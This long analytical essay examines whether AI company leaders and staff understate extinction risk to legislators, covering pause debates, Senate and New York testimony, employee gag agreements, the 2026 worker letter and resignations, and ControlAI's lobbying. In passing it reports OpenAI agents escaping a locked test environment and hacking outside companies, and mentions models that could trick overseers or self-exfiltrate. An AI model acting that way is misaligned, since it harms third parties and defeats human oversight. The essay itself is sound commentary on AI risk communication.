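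His opinion depended on the kind of pause. He thought a US moratorium passed as law with broad public support would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first. He thought a pause would be bad if it rested on executive orders, was enforced inconsistently, and was likely to end when the other party took power. Greenblatt, by contrast, guessed that a pause by executive order would lower the risk, though he may have had a more durable order in mind. People who think the danger is severe can still sincerely disagree about whether a particular pause would help.

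The two posts confirm the first part of the charge, since both men thought a world that took the danger seriously would pause. They rebut the second part from late October 2023 onwards, because both men had by then published that belief under their own names. The months before are less clear. Christiano says he wrote to explain how RSPs relate to regulation, after some pushback, and a post of that length was probably under way before anyone accused him of silence. Karnofsky evidently hadn't made his position clear, since people were asking him for it. He says he hadn't held this view a few years earlier, and he worried that people would mistake his lack of advocacy for opposition. One commenter, noting his influence over hundreds of millions of dollars in grants, was surprised at how quiet he and Open Philanthropy had been since GPT-4 came out in March. It seems fair to call Karnofsky "late"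 by some months.

Another commenter largely agreed with the first half of Karnofsky's post, and wondered how far his conflicts of interest explained his support for RSPs. But people without a stake in Anthropic also raise his worry about partial pauses.

Both men published on forums that AI safety people read. A congressional aide who wanted to know what an RSP was would more likely have found the announcement by ARC Evals, since renamed METR. One reader asked Karnofsky if something like his sentence about pausing could go at the top of that announcement. He replied that METR had edited the post along those lines, and pointed especially to a footnote.

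The comments under Christiano's post also show insiders considering how their words will sound. A commenter who had helped draft the testing methods in Anthropic's policy wrote that, if they ran the world, they wouldn't be scaling up current systems. Another objected to a paper that urged people to "take seriously the possibility" of AI outperforming humans in many critical areas within two decades. They thought AI would more likely than not do so in *all* critical areas by then, and called the paper's wording a severe understatement that might undermine urgency. They also worried that "autonomous replication", an AI system copying and sustaining itself, sounded too much like science fiction to come first on a list of dangers, though they still thought it was good to test for. Ordering a list by how it will sound isn't dishonest, but a few such choices by different people could produce the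 pattern that critics complain about without anyone deciding to hide anything.

### What legislators have heard

Congressional aides and think tank advisers mostly talk in private, so the public record mainly covers people who testify. The 2024 record was mixed. The findings in California's SB 1047 left out extinction, but the committee analysis mentioned it.

By autumn 2026, some witnesses were speaking very plainly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who runs a small research nonprofit, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reproduces his opening remarks. Five days later, the New York City Council questioned former AI company researchers and the companies' representatives (Dugan, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*).

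| Witness | Position | How the witness described the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, US Senate | Left OpenAI | Companies are racing to superintelligence; humans would be like a board of directors over a company made up entirely of AIs |
| Jacob Coxon, New York | Left Anthropic in September 2026 | "more likely than not that humanity loses control to AI", possibly ending in extinction |
| Alex Turner, New York | Left Google DeepMind | "We are racing to build and grow our own adversary here at home" |
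| Morgan Dwyer, New York | OpenAI's head of policy development | Didn't know the probability; no level from 1% to 20% is "remotely acceptable" |

The first three speakers had left their companies and the fourth hadn't, as the critics would predict. Kokotajlo told the senators that he had resigned partly to speak more freely. That is direct evidence that at least one insider felt constrained, though he didn't say what he would have told them if he had stayed. He also gave a probability for a defined event by a set date, which critics want everyone to do. He put the chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%, and made clear that this was his personal guess.

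But people with higher risk estimates are also more likely to resign, so a difference between those who leave and those who stay doesn't prove that the stayers hold back. A job at an AI company also doesn't always prevent plain speech. According to *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction* in The Indian Express, Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. But he was a researcher writing on social media, while a head of policy who gives a number at a hearing commits her company to it.

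Dwyer's answer is hard to classify for the same reason as Matheny's in 2023. The council's speaker had asked the company representatives to quantify the worst-case risk, and Gioino (2026) reports in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't say how big it was. Dwyer's "I don't know" hides her private estimate if she has one and is true if she doesn't. Either way, her answer was less soothing than Matheny's, because saying that even a 1% chance is unacceptable doesn't suggest that the danger is remote. But it left out whether OpenAI's policy staff think the chance is nearer 1% or 20%, which a council deciding whether it needs a "kill switch" for AI would want to know.

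## What AI company leaders and staff say about the danger

People who run or work for AI companies discuss the danger publicly far more often than congressional aides do, and they have far more money at stake. In April 2026, four people who take the danger seriously argued online about whether those companies' leaders, and the funders close to them, describe it honestly.

### An argument among the worried

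Rob Bensinger has worked for 13 years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Soares leads. Asked what effective altruists had done badly on AI risk, he answered that many of them are too strategic about what they say instead of simply reporting their impressions. He directed this criticism at Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people". He said they believe that worried people should together play down their concerns, to avoid looking alarmist and to save their influence for later. He also described a culture of caginess and soft-pedalling that he said had damaged public discussion of AI.

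Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that this was untrue, noting that Karnofsky had put his p(doom) at 50% and had said the world would probably pause if everyone thought as he did. Amodei had put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and had said he wished there were five or ten more years before AGI. Alexander thought both men had said plainly how worried they were. He thought they hadn't called every strategy except a pause hopeless because they didn't believe it. He also defended careful wording, because he often meets people who say his writing got them to take AI risk seriously after MIRI had put them off.

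Bensinger answered that anyone who goes looking can find a frightening quotation. He proposed instead averaging a company's statements, weighted by how visible the company tries to make them, and asking whether the result would inform someone who knew nothing about the subject. Amodei gave his 25% because an interviewer asked for a number. Bensinger said that Anthropic had never put a similarly urgent warning on its front page or asked readers to write to their congressman.

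Suppose a company publishes one frank essay about the danger and fifty cheerful product announcements in a year, and each reaches a million people. Every statement may be true, but only about 2% of what readers see mentions the danger. The company would fail Bensinger's test, though it would pass any honesty test applied to each statement separately.

His test measures how well a company informs the public, which isn't quite the same as honesty. Nobody expects the launch notice for a coding assistant to discuss extinction, so leaving it out misleads nobody. Bensinger answers that people who build something that endangers everyone owe the public much louder warnings than an ordinary speaker does. That seems right. A drug company has to print the serious side effects on the packet, even if its chairman mentions them on stage when asked. But how loud the warning should be depends on how large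 the company thinks the danger is, and Shlegeris thought Bensinger had got people's beliefs wrong.

Shlegeris talks regularly with the people who worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, and he guessed that Bensinger had spent less than 40 hours of his life doing so. He listed Karnofsky, Cotra and Carlsmith among those who had been reasonably honest in public about catastrophic risk, and said that none of this group had ever made him feel pressure to play down his own concerns. He thought that some effective altruists equivocate, but that the Open Philanthropy people do so less than many others. Shlegeris thinks that Amodei sincerely puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5%. He considers this view indefensible, but if Amodei does hold it, he isn't understating the risk as he sees it when he sounds calm about AI takeover.

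Alexander mostly accepted this correction and added that he thinks Amodei sees a pretty high risk of something like permanent dictatorship. If both are right, most of Amodei's 25% covers disasters that people cause with AI. A listener can't tell from "things go really, really badly" which disasters the speaker means, so Alexander's best quotation is weaker evidence of candour about AI takeover than it looks.

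Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought Shlegeris was defending the wrong people, since hardly any of those he listed still worked for the funder. Habryka read the complaint as mainly about Anthropic's leaders, and found it reasonably accurate about them, though worded a little unfairly. He also thought the company and the wider community were hard to separate, because by his count Anthropic employs about 55% of effective altruism's safety talent. Habryka recalled some Open Philanthropy staff saying things years ago that were closer to Bensinger's summary. Shlegeris didn't remember this, and Habryka offered to look for quotations but didn't produce any.

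Bensinger then apologised for blurring several groups together and accepted that many people at the funder have very reasonable views. He didn't withdraw what he had said about Anthropic's leaders.

### What Altman and Amodei told senators

In 2015 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read that line back to him, suggested that he may have had the effect on jobs in mind, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, told the senators that Altman's worst fear wasn't employment and that Altman still hadn't said what it was. Altman then said the industry might cause significant harm to the world, and that if the technology went wrong, it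 could go quite wrong.

Blumenthal had made the evasion easy by suggesting jobs himself, and Altman might have changed his mind since 2015. But two weeks later Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Asked directly about the greatest worry, he had answered with a true statement about a lesser one, much as the adviser had when answering about bioweapons.

Bensinger's main exhibit against Amodei is a sentence from his written testimony to the same Senate subcommittee in July 2023. Set beside his later statements, it looks mild:

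| Date | Audience | What Amodei said |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Senate subcommittee, in writing | Long-term risks are "abstract and distant", so policy may do best to approach them through nearer ones |
| October 2023 | Podcast listeners | 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation |
| September 2025 | Conference audience, when asked | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" |
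| January 2026 | Readers of his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* | Humanity needs to wake up |
| September 2026 | Readers of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Companies should let outside evaluators in and coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments should cooperate globally |

The table doesn't prove that Amodei softens his message for politicians, since most of the alarming statements came years after the testimony, when the technology had advanced. The October 2023 interview is better evidence because it came only three months after the testimony, but the interviewer and the senators asked different questions, and his range covered misuse of AI as well as loss of control. He also told the senators in the same testimony that a powerful enough AI without safeguards might threaten humanity as a whole.

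Amodei also told the senators that he preferred to talk about nearer dangers because dealing with them would be practice for the larger ones. Because he gave his reason, this substitution misleads people much less than the usual kind. His use of the word "distant" is harder to defend. Bensinger objects that nobody who expects very powerful AI as soon as Amodei does can call its dangers distant, and a senator who read the word would probably have thought of several decades.

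Alexander and Bensinger also disagreed about Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Alexander gave Amodei credit for calling it absurd for policymakers to shrug at the risks. Bensinger thought the essay caricatured the people who are most worried, and dismissed the chance of an agreement with China in a way that could make failure more likely. When the essay came out, Greenblatt thought it strongly implied that Anthropic had the problem covered, and that the risk would be acceptable if Anthropic were leading the field with a little time to spare. He called it unhealthy for a company to give that impression if it believes the risk would be very high even then, and he expected that many of Anthropic's safety staff didn't believe it had the problem covered.

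Greenblatt also wanted Amodei to separate what a reasonable government would do from what he thinks is politically possible. He guessed that Amodei would support very strong government action if there were more political will for it. If so, Amodei is advocating a second-best policy in the essay without saying so, whereas Christiano stated both his ideal and his practical proposal in 2023. But Shlegeris's account of Amodei makes it less likely that his reassuring tone hides a much darker view.

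### What holds employees back

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the terms after Vox reported them. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar promises, and said it wouldn't enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

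Equity also affects people who stay. In September 2026 Anthropic was planning to list its shares within weeks, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. An employee who starts a scandal just before a listing may cost all their colleagues money, including their friends, which could discourage them from speaking out.

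In a September 2025 post, Buteau and Bagiński claimed that many people who join AI companies to reduce the danger privately think the race is unacceptably likely to end in human disempowerment or extinction, and would prefer a ban on AGI. They wanted these people to say so in public, and to add that a saner world would agree not to build such systems until it knew how to do so safely.

Some company staff replied by doing roughly that. One, who works on making Anthropic's models more capable, called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless". They were about 70% sure that a global moratorium lasting a few decades would be a substantial improvement, and less sure if it left out hardware and algorithms. They regularly said such things inside Anthropic with few repercussions, but thought that people at AI companies tend to be cagier than is ideal. Buteau and Bagiński were right about some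 staff but not all. An OpenAI employee thought the odds of superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades were tiny, and felt good about speeding up the work.

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, made the fullest case against their advice. He thought that a ban was politically out of reach and that governments would probably carry it out badly. If he campaigned publicly, it would be for something more likely to happen. He also didn't accept that alignment is so hard that every other plan is doomed. He expected that a public statement from him would either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues whose cooperation he needed. He worried that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as radical troublemakers, and thought this had already happened to some extent. He reminded readers that a person who declines to speak out may simply disagree with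 them.

Nanda then described how media appearances work at a large company. An employee can speak on a podcast or to a journalist partly because the company trusts them not to say anything that could become a damaging headline. The communications department often requires the right to edit the recording. An employee who causes trouble may not get permission again, and the podcast's hosts don't want to lose access to the company's other staff. An employee who goes ahead after being told not to could be fired. A speaker can say some alarming things safely by using jargon, such as "self exfiltration" for a model escaping from its data centre.

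He tries to say only true things in interviews and to avoid topics where he can't say anything worthwhile. He thinks listeners should assume that anyone representing a large company isn't fully speaking their mind. But he admitted that someone who didn't know this might draw some incorrect conclusions from his recent podcast appearance. He called this a real drawback but thought it was worth accepting.

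This is unusually good evidence because a man with a reputation to protect is describing his own conduct, not accusing anyone else. It shows how a company can make its staff sound calmer than they are without anybody lying or ordering anyone to lie. Nanda's advice to listeners doesn't remove the problem, because politicians and the public can't correct for a convention they haven't heard of. Even those who do correct for it can't tell whether to read a researcher's 5% as 10% or 50%.

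Soares replied that a researcher could mention in a friendly tone, rather than give a speech, that the whole situation is ridiculous and that stopping would be better, and then get on with the interview. He thinks that a company that withdraws someone's permission to speak over such a remark is using its safety research to look respectable, and that the researcher should consider leaving and saying why. Nanda thought this read too much into an ordinary bureaucracy, because the people who approve interviews are there to avoid bad publicity, and their decisions are weak evidence of whether the engineers would adopt a safer technique.

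Both may be right, because a company can be a good place to make AI safer but a bad place from which to warn the public. The public, however, hears only whether staff warn them.

A researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind sided with Soares. They remembered a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, especially at OpenAI, though in hindsight they often couldn't identify a concrete consequence worth fearing. At one point they hardly cared whether they stayed at OpenAI but were still scared of making people angry enough to fire them.

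Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that objections from staff are surprisingly effective because companies fear that employees will come to see them as the bad guys and leave. In July 2025 Wiblin also interviewed Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic. Karnofsky rated humanity's handling of AI as probably close to 0 out of 10 and said that the world should ideally move a lot slower. He repeated that he is married to Anthropic's president. Karnofsky was candid, though Bensinger would object that a long podcast interview reaches few people who aren't already interested.

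Karnofsky also rejected the idea that the companies all wish they could slow down. He thought that too many of the people building AI don't want to slow down, and that some don't believe in the risks at all. If he is right, many people in the industry are not understating the danger as they see it.

### What changed in 2026

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). At the same time, it disclosed that its AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

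A week later, on 28 July, staff at several companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 had signed, including some senior executives. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement.

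Ten months earlier, Nanda had said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 company employees, out of thousands, would say what Soares wanted them to say, which was "please shut everyone down including me". The letter doesn't prove him wrong, because the signatories asked only for a way to slow AI development that someone might use one day. Employees could sign whether they thought it would never be needed or would use it tomorrow. Signing was also safe once the employers had approved it. But the letter did make it ordinary for company staff to say that AI development might have to slow down.

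In September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a much blunter thread on X, in which he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over 'out of control' AI fears* quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people "express fear privately". Coxon claimed to have heard both versions himself, whereas Bensinger had argued mostly from public statements.

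Coxon named nobody, so no one can check his claim against particular people, and someone who has just resigned over safety may remember the most frightening conversations best. He also described his two employers differently. At Anthropic, he said, people understand the stakes well but feel they have to win the race because nobody else will act responsibly. At OpenAI, he said, many people haven't deeply absorbed what is at stake. People who haven't absorbed the stakes aren't understating their beliefs.

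Two people who still worked at Anthropic backed much of what he had written. Besides giving his estimate of more than 10%, Hubinger wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. This supports Greenblatt's guess in January that some of Anthropic's safety staff wouldn't say the company had the problem covered. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Hubinger also said that current models are not an extinction threat, as did Coxon in a television interview. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are more concerned.

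Others joined in over the next few days. Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone, and that thinking about how to prevent this had been "literally my day job", according to NDTV's *Jacob's Right* (2026). Within two days, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) had gathered warnings from nine AI experts, and Coxon's post about his colleagues had 24 million views. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman said he agreed that the industry needed to do so.

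The companies did not become blunt about everything at once. Nolan reported in September that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI had been arguing that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions more reliably most of the time. The same models can do more harm when they don't. On 28 August, OpenAI had also begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. A senator who hears that a technology may kill everyone, but sees its makers speeding up, may reasonably conclude that they don't mean it. Soares says elected officials have told him something like this.

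Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its share sale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Investors can sue a company over risks it leaves out of a prospectus, so the listing is little evidence of how worried anyone is. Wiblin criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been quietly circulating. Under the bill, the government could halt the training of a model only by persuading a single federal court in Washington that the danger was imminent, and each order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin thought it unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would meet that test.

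It would be odd for people who share Hubinger's estimate to want such a weak law. They may distrust the government that would enforce it, or the company may be protecting its business. If the people who approved the draft privately think a much stronger law would be better, the company is advocating a second-best law that it would profit from. That is worse than a poorly paid campaigner making the same compromise, because she wouldn't get rich from it.

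Critics have also accused Anthropic of playing down its ties to effective altruism. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* quotes an early employee who said that effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization or anything", and points out that Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the movement's giving pledge and once shared a house with Karnofsky and Christiano. Both statements may be true, since the employee was describing the company and not its founders' pasts. But the shared house is relevant to whether Anthropic, its former funders and its admirers reached similar opinions independently.

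### Hidden fears, new fears or safer speech

Company staff may have sounded more alarmed in 2026 because they stopped hiding a fear they already had, because they became more afraid, or because speaking out became less risky for them. The explanation can differ from person to person, and more than one can apply to the same person.

Hubinger is the clearest case of someone whose candour didn't change much. In the 2025 thread, Soares was already citing him as proof that a person could call for the world to stop and keep a job at Anthropic. The millions of readers were new, and they came because Coxon had resigned. The figure wasn't extreme by the field's standards. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing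 control of advanced AI. Those answers were available four years before journalists were astonished, in September 2026, to learn what AI researchers believe. The narrower event can't be likelier than the broader one, so neither answer should be treated as precise.

Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, seems to have become more worried. A few hours before Coxon resigned, Clark posted that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). If that is true, he wasn't hiding this doubt in 2025, because he didn't yet have it. Over the summer, OpenAI's own agents had broken out of a test and attacked other companies, which gave people in his position good reason to reconsider. A new warning therefore doesn't necessarily show that the person was hiding their concerns earlier.

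The evidence that people at AI companies hid their fear comes from Coxon's testimony, Nanda's description of his own interviews, and the former OpenAI researcher's memory of being scared to speak. These accounts agree, and they come from people at different companies with different opinions about what staff should do, so many employees who talked to the press before 2026 probably sounded calmer than they were. The accounts don't show how much calmer, and they concern employees much more than chief executives, whose private estimates of the danger are known mostly through hearsay.

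The secondhand accounts conflict. Marks says that the most senior people are the most concerned. But according to Tom's Hardware, Axios later spoke to more than two dozen sources, and some of the employees among them felt that executives had become "out of touch" with how severe the risks are. Marks may be describing senior researchers while the employees are describing managers, or the companies may differ. Shlegeris's view that Amodei doesn't find AI takeover very plausible fits the employees' complaint better than it fits Coxon's account of private fear.

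It became easier for AI company staff to speak about the danger during 2026, after many of their colleagues signed a letter that their employers endorsed, and after Hubinger and Marks agreed with Coxon while working at Anthropic. Speaking still wasn't entirely safe. The researcher who told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully" stayed anonymous, even though that claim was much milder than Hubinger's.

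## Whether plain warnings persuade policymakers

Staff at AI companies probably risk less by speaking plainly than they did in 2025, but an adviser in Washington still has to guess how a legislator will react. Soares expects a blunt warning to be received better than a softened one. The drafter of SB 1047 thought boldness ruined the bill's chances, and tlevin fears it also discredits modest proposals. These are predictions about how listeners react, so someone could test them.

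Nobody has tested well whether plain warnings persuade policymakers. People who brief lawmakers can describe how they respond, but are usually judging their own work. Randomised experiments can measure a message's effect, though researchers have mostly run them on the public.

### What briefers and campaigners report

The weakest evidence is one person's memory of a campaign. A commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* had spent about a year at PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a global pause in frontier development until it can be done safely. They had assumed that people who joined for other reasons would later accept the extinction argument, much as people who go vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral case. The organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Media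 campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The commenter now thinks that extinction should be at the front of everything PauseAI does.

This person turned against their own earlier plan, which makes their report more believable. But they don't mention anyone trying the extinction message on the same artists, who might have ignored that too.

Other campaigners have concluded the opposite. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that talk of extinction won't "get hundreds of people to show up to a protest". PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, contrasts that turnout with the more than 1,800 people in a small Pennsylvania town who signed a petition that stopped a data centre. The contrast is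 less striking than it looks, because signing a petition takes far less time than marching.

Soares's evidence from his book is better, because he says roughly how many people he asked. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for comments on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Five praised it strongly and one said they had no time. The other, the retired general Jack Shanahan, who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote that he doubted the current path of AI development would lead to extinction, but that the book's proposals deserved serious consideration.

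Soares says that when he and Yudkowsky sought endorsements, they sent cold emails to famous people such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, and few replied. Most people who work in AI declined to comment. Nearly all the acquaintances of acquaintances, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, reacted well. The five out of seven therefore comes from one of the groups that responded best.

The endorsements show that people with careers in security will publicly praise a book with a very blunt title. They don't show that the book changed their minds, or that a milder one would have done worse. Some of the endorsements also commit the person to little. Suzanne Spaulding, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, wrote only that the book raises "an incredibly serious issue".

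The most awkward fact for Soares is that serving officials were reluctant to speak publicly. The security professionals quoted in Soares's *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* had all left government. Most elected officials declined to comment, including some who praised the book in private, and when Soares wrote his post no member of Congress had been willing to endorse the book publicly. So some politicians liked the message but thought saying so would hurt them. This supports Soares's view of what politicians privately think, but it also supports the insiders who worry about embarrassing them.

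### Reports from Congress

People who brief Congress have had little trouble getting meetings. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (Akash and hath) discusses the 50 to 70 meetings that Akash had with staffers in May and June 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out. This offers some reassurance to advisers who fear that nobody will meet them if they mention catastrophe, though a staffer who agrees to a meeting doesn't necessarily agree with the visitor.

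Party politics may matter more than wording. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, an advocate who talks to Republican staffers reports that even in 2025 they weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks from AI, but were waiting to learn the Trump administration's position. If that is right, a bolder or gentler pitch would not have moved them much at the time.

There is also evidence that policymakers' concern can fade. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a loose campaign, led by IBM and Meta, which argued that AI is more a business opportunity than an existential danger and that strict rules would help China. It reports that the campaign had already led key lawmakers to tone down some of their more worried remarks. Someone who briefs a policymaker may therefore not know whether later lobbying has weakened the briefing's effect.

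### ControlAI's signatures

The most easily counted results come from ControlAI, the group that campaigned against RSPs in 2023. In December 2024 its advisers began cold-calling UK lawmakers to brief them on extinction risk and superintelligence, although policy experts had told the group that politicians couldn't hear about such things. Alfour, who devised the plan, wrote in February 2026 that they had briefed more than 150 lawmakers and that 112 had backed the campaign. He concluded that persuasion is "literally the easiest step" and that the hard part is getting lawmakers' attention and informing them.

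What the lawmakers signed is milder than the briefings. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has three parts:

- Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- Specialised AI is good for growth, innovation and public services, but "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security".
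- The UK can have the benefits and manage the risks by keeping its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

A signatory personally endorses the claim about security and the call for regulation. On extinction, they agree only that other people have warned of it, which is true whether or not the warning is right. The adviser's "tail risk" answer to the senator was similar, since she attributed the worry to "some serious people". ControlAI's sentence is much more alarming than hers and doesn't mislead anyone, but an MP who finds extinction far-fetched could sign it honestly. The 112 signatures therefore don't show that 112 lawmakers think AI may kill everyone. The statement also doesn't mention a halt.

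García Martínez, one of ControlAI's advisers, explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that if she says AI poses an extinction risk, the listener asks how, and she has to prove it without any authority of her own. So she shows them the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and lets them read the list of signatories. Most of the parliamentarians she met knew little about AI, and one staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. Her method states the danger plainly but relies on the reputations of people who had already spoken up.

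Parliamentarians are polite and won't tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time, so García Martínez ignores compliments and counts actions, such as public support or an introduction to a colleague. By mid-May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers she had briefed had backed the campaign. Soares's encouraging dinners would be easier to interpret if he had kept a similar count.

A commenter under Alfour's post was unimpressed by the total of 112 supporters, counting only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among them. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The commenter looked up five of the MPs and found that one, Ben Lake, had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, they found either nothing about AI or remarks on subjects such as deepfakes and data centres. They also pointed out that 33 MPs had signed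 a motion that February about the harm chatbots might do to children, so getting 35 MPs to sign a worried statement about AI may not be hard.

Alfour answered that he was refuting the claim that politicians couldn't hear about extinction. The signatures do refute it, at least in Britain, where lawmakers were willing to have their names associated with the word. But he also claimed that his approach works better than the alternatives, and the signatures don't show that.

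In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza and a co-author tried to supply a comparison. They belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI, which commented on their draft, and they declare the conflict of interest. By 5 May 2026, they report, ControlAI had 125 supporters, with 93 at Westminster split almost evenly between the two houses. About 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. They compared the campaign with eight others, including these three:

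| Campaign | Parliamentary supporters | Time | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125, of whom roughly 46 were MPs | 16 months | Signed the campaign statement |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5½ years | Backed the bill |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | About 12 months | Backed a referendum |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3½ years | Signed a motion; Parliament then passed the Climate Change Act |

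ControlAI gained supporters about twice as fast as Zero Hour, even though it had about three people working on Parliament and an unfamiliar cause. Counting only MPs, it gained them more slowly than the People's Pledge, but that campaign had rich, well-connected backers and a popular demand. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of mentioning extinction, which would require comparing ControlAI with a similar team that asked the same lawmakers to support AI regulation for milder reasons.

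Alfour expected the support to snowball, but there was no obvious sign of that by the end of July. Support grew by about eight names a month up to his post and by about five a month over the next three months. Fortune (2026) still gave the figure as more than 125 at the end of July, though the journalists may have used an old count.

The strongest sign of persuasion is that a few supporters later sought legislation. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It would also require the government to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. Another of Alfour's critics had distinguished "fake" political actions, like signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, like passing a law that stops people making a lot of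 money. The amendment is somewhere between the two, because it would create a specific power but the House of Commons hadn't considered it by May.

ControlAI has since taken the same approach abroad. Leahy, who co-wrote the 2023 post about lying, now directs its American work. He also testified at Canadian parliamentary hearings, which Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* credits to the group's briefings. Lgonza and the co-author report meeting 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, but they don't say how many of those people came to agree.

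### Before and after a talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who attended a talk by Soares at Harvard in March 2026. Attendees gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that nobody outside the AI companies intervened much. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience also asked questions.

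Of roughly 180 people, 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same. Newcomers' estimates shifted the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

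The blunt talk evidently didn't repel this audience. But people who spend a weekday evening listening to Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are unusual, and they started at about 50%, when the typical AI researcher in a 2023 survey said 5%. There was no control group, so nobody knows what a gentler talk would have done. Some people may also have felt obliged to give a higher number after listening to Soares, who then co-wrote the paper about it. For a policy adviser, the experts are the worrying part of the result, because the aides who advise senators on AI are likely to know more than a newcomer, although two people changing their minds is almost no evidence.

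### Randomised experiments on the message

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, randomly assigning some to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups were probably due to the headlines. The headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. People still worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

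The experiments are fairly good evidence against the idea that worrying about extinction makes a person worry less about discrimination or lost jobs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, notes that they don't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention. A senator's time is limited, much like a regulator's budget, so an hour spent on one danger can't be spent on another. The experiments therefore can't settle Soares's complaint that meetings about bioweapons take up time that should go to loss of control.

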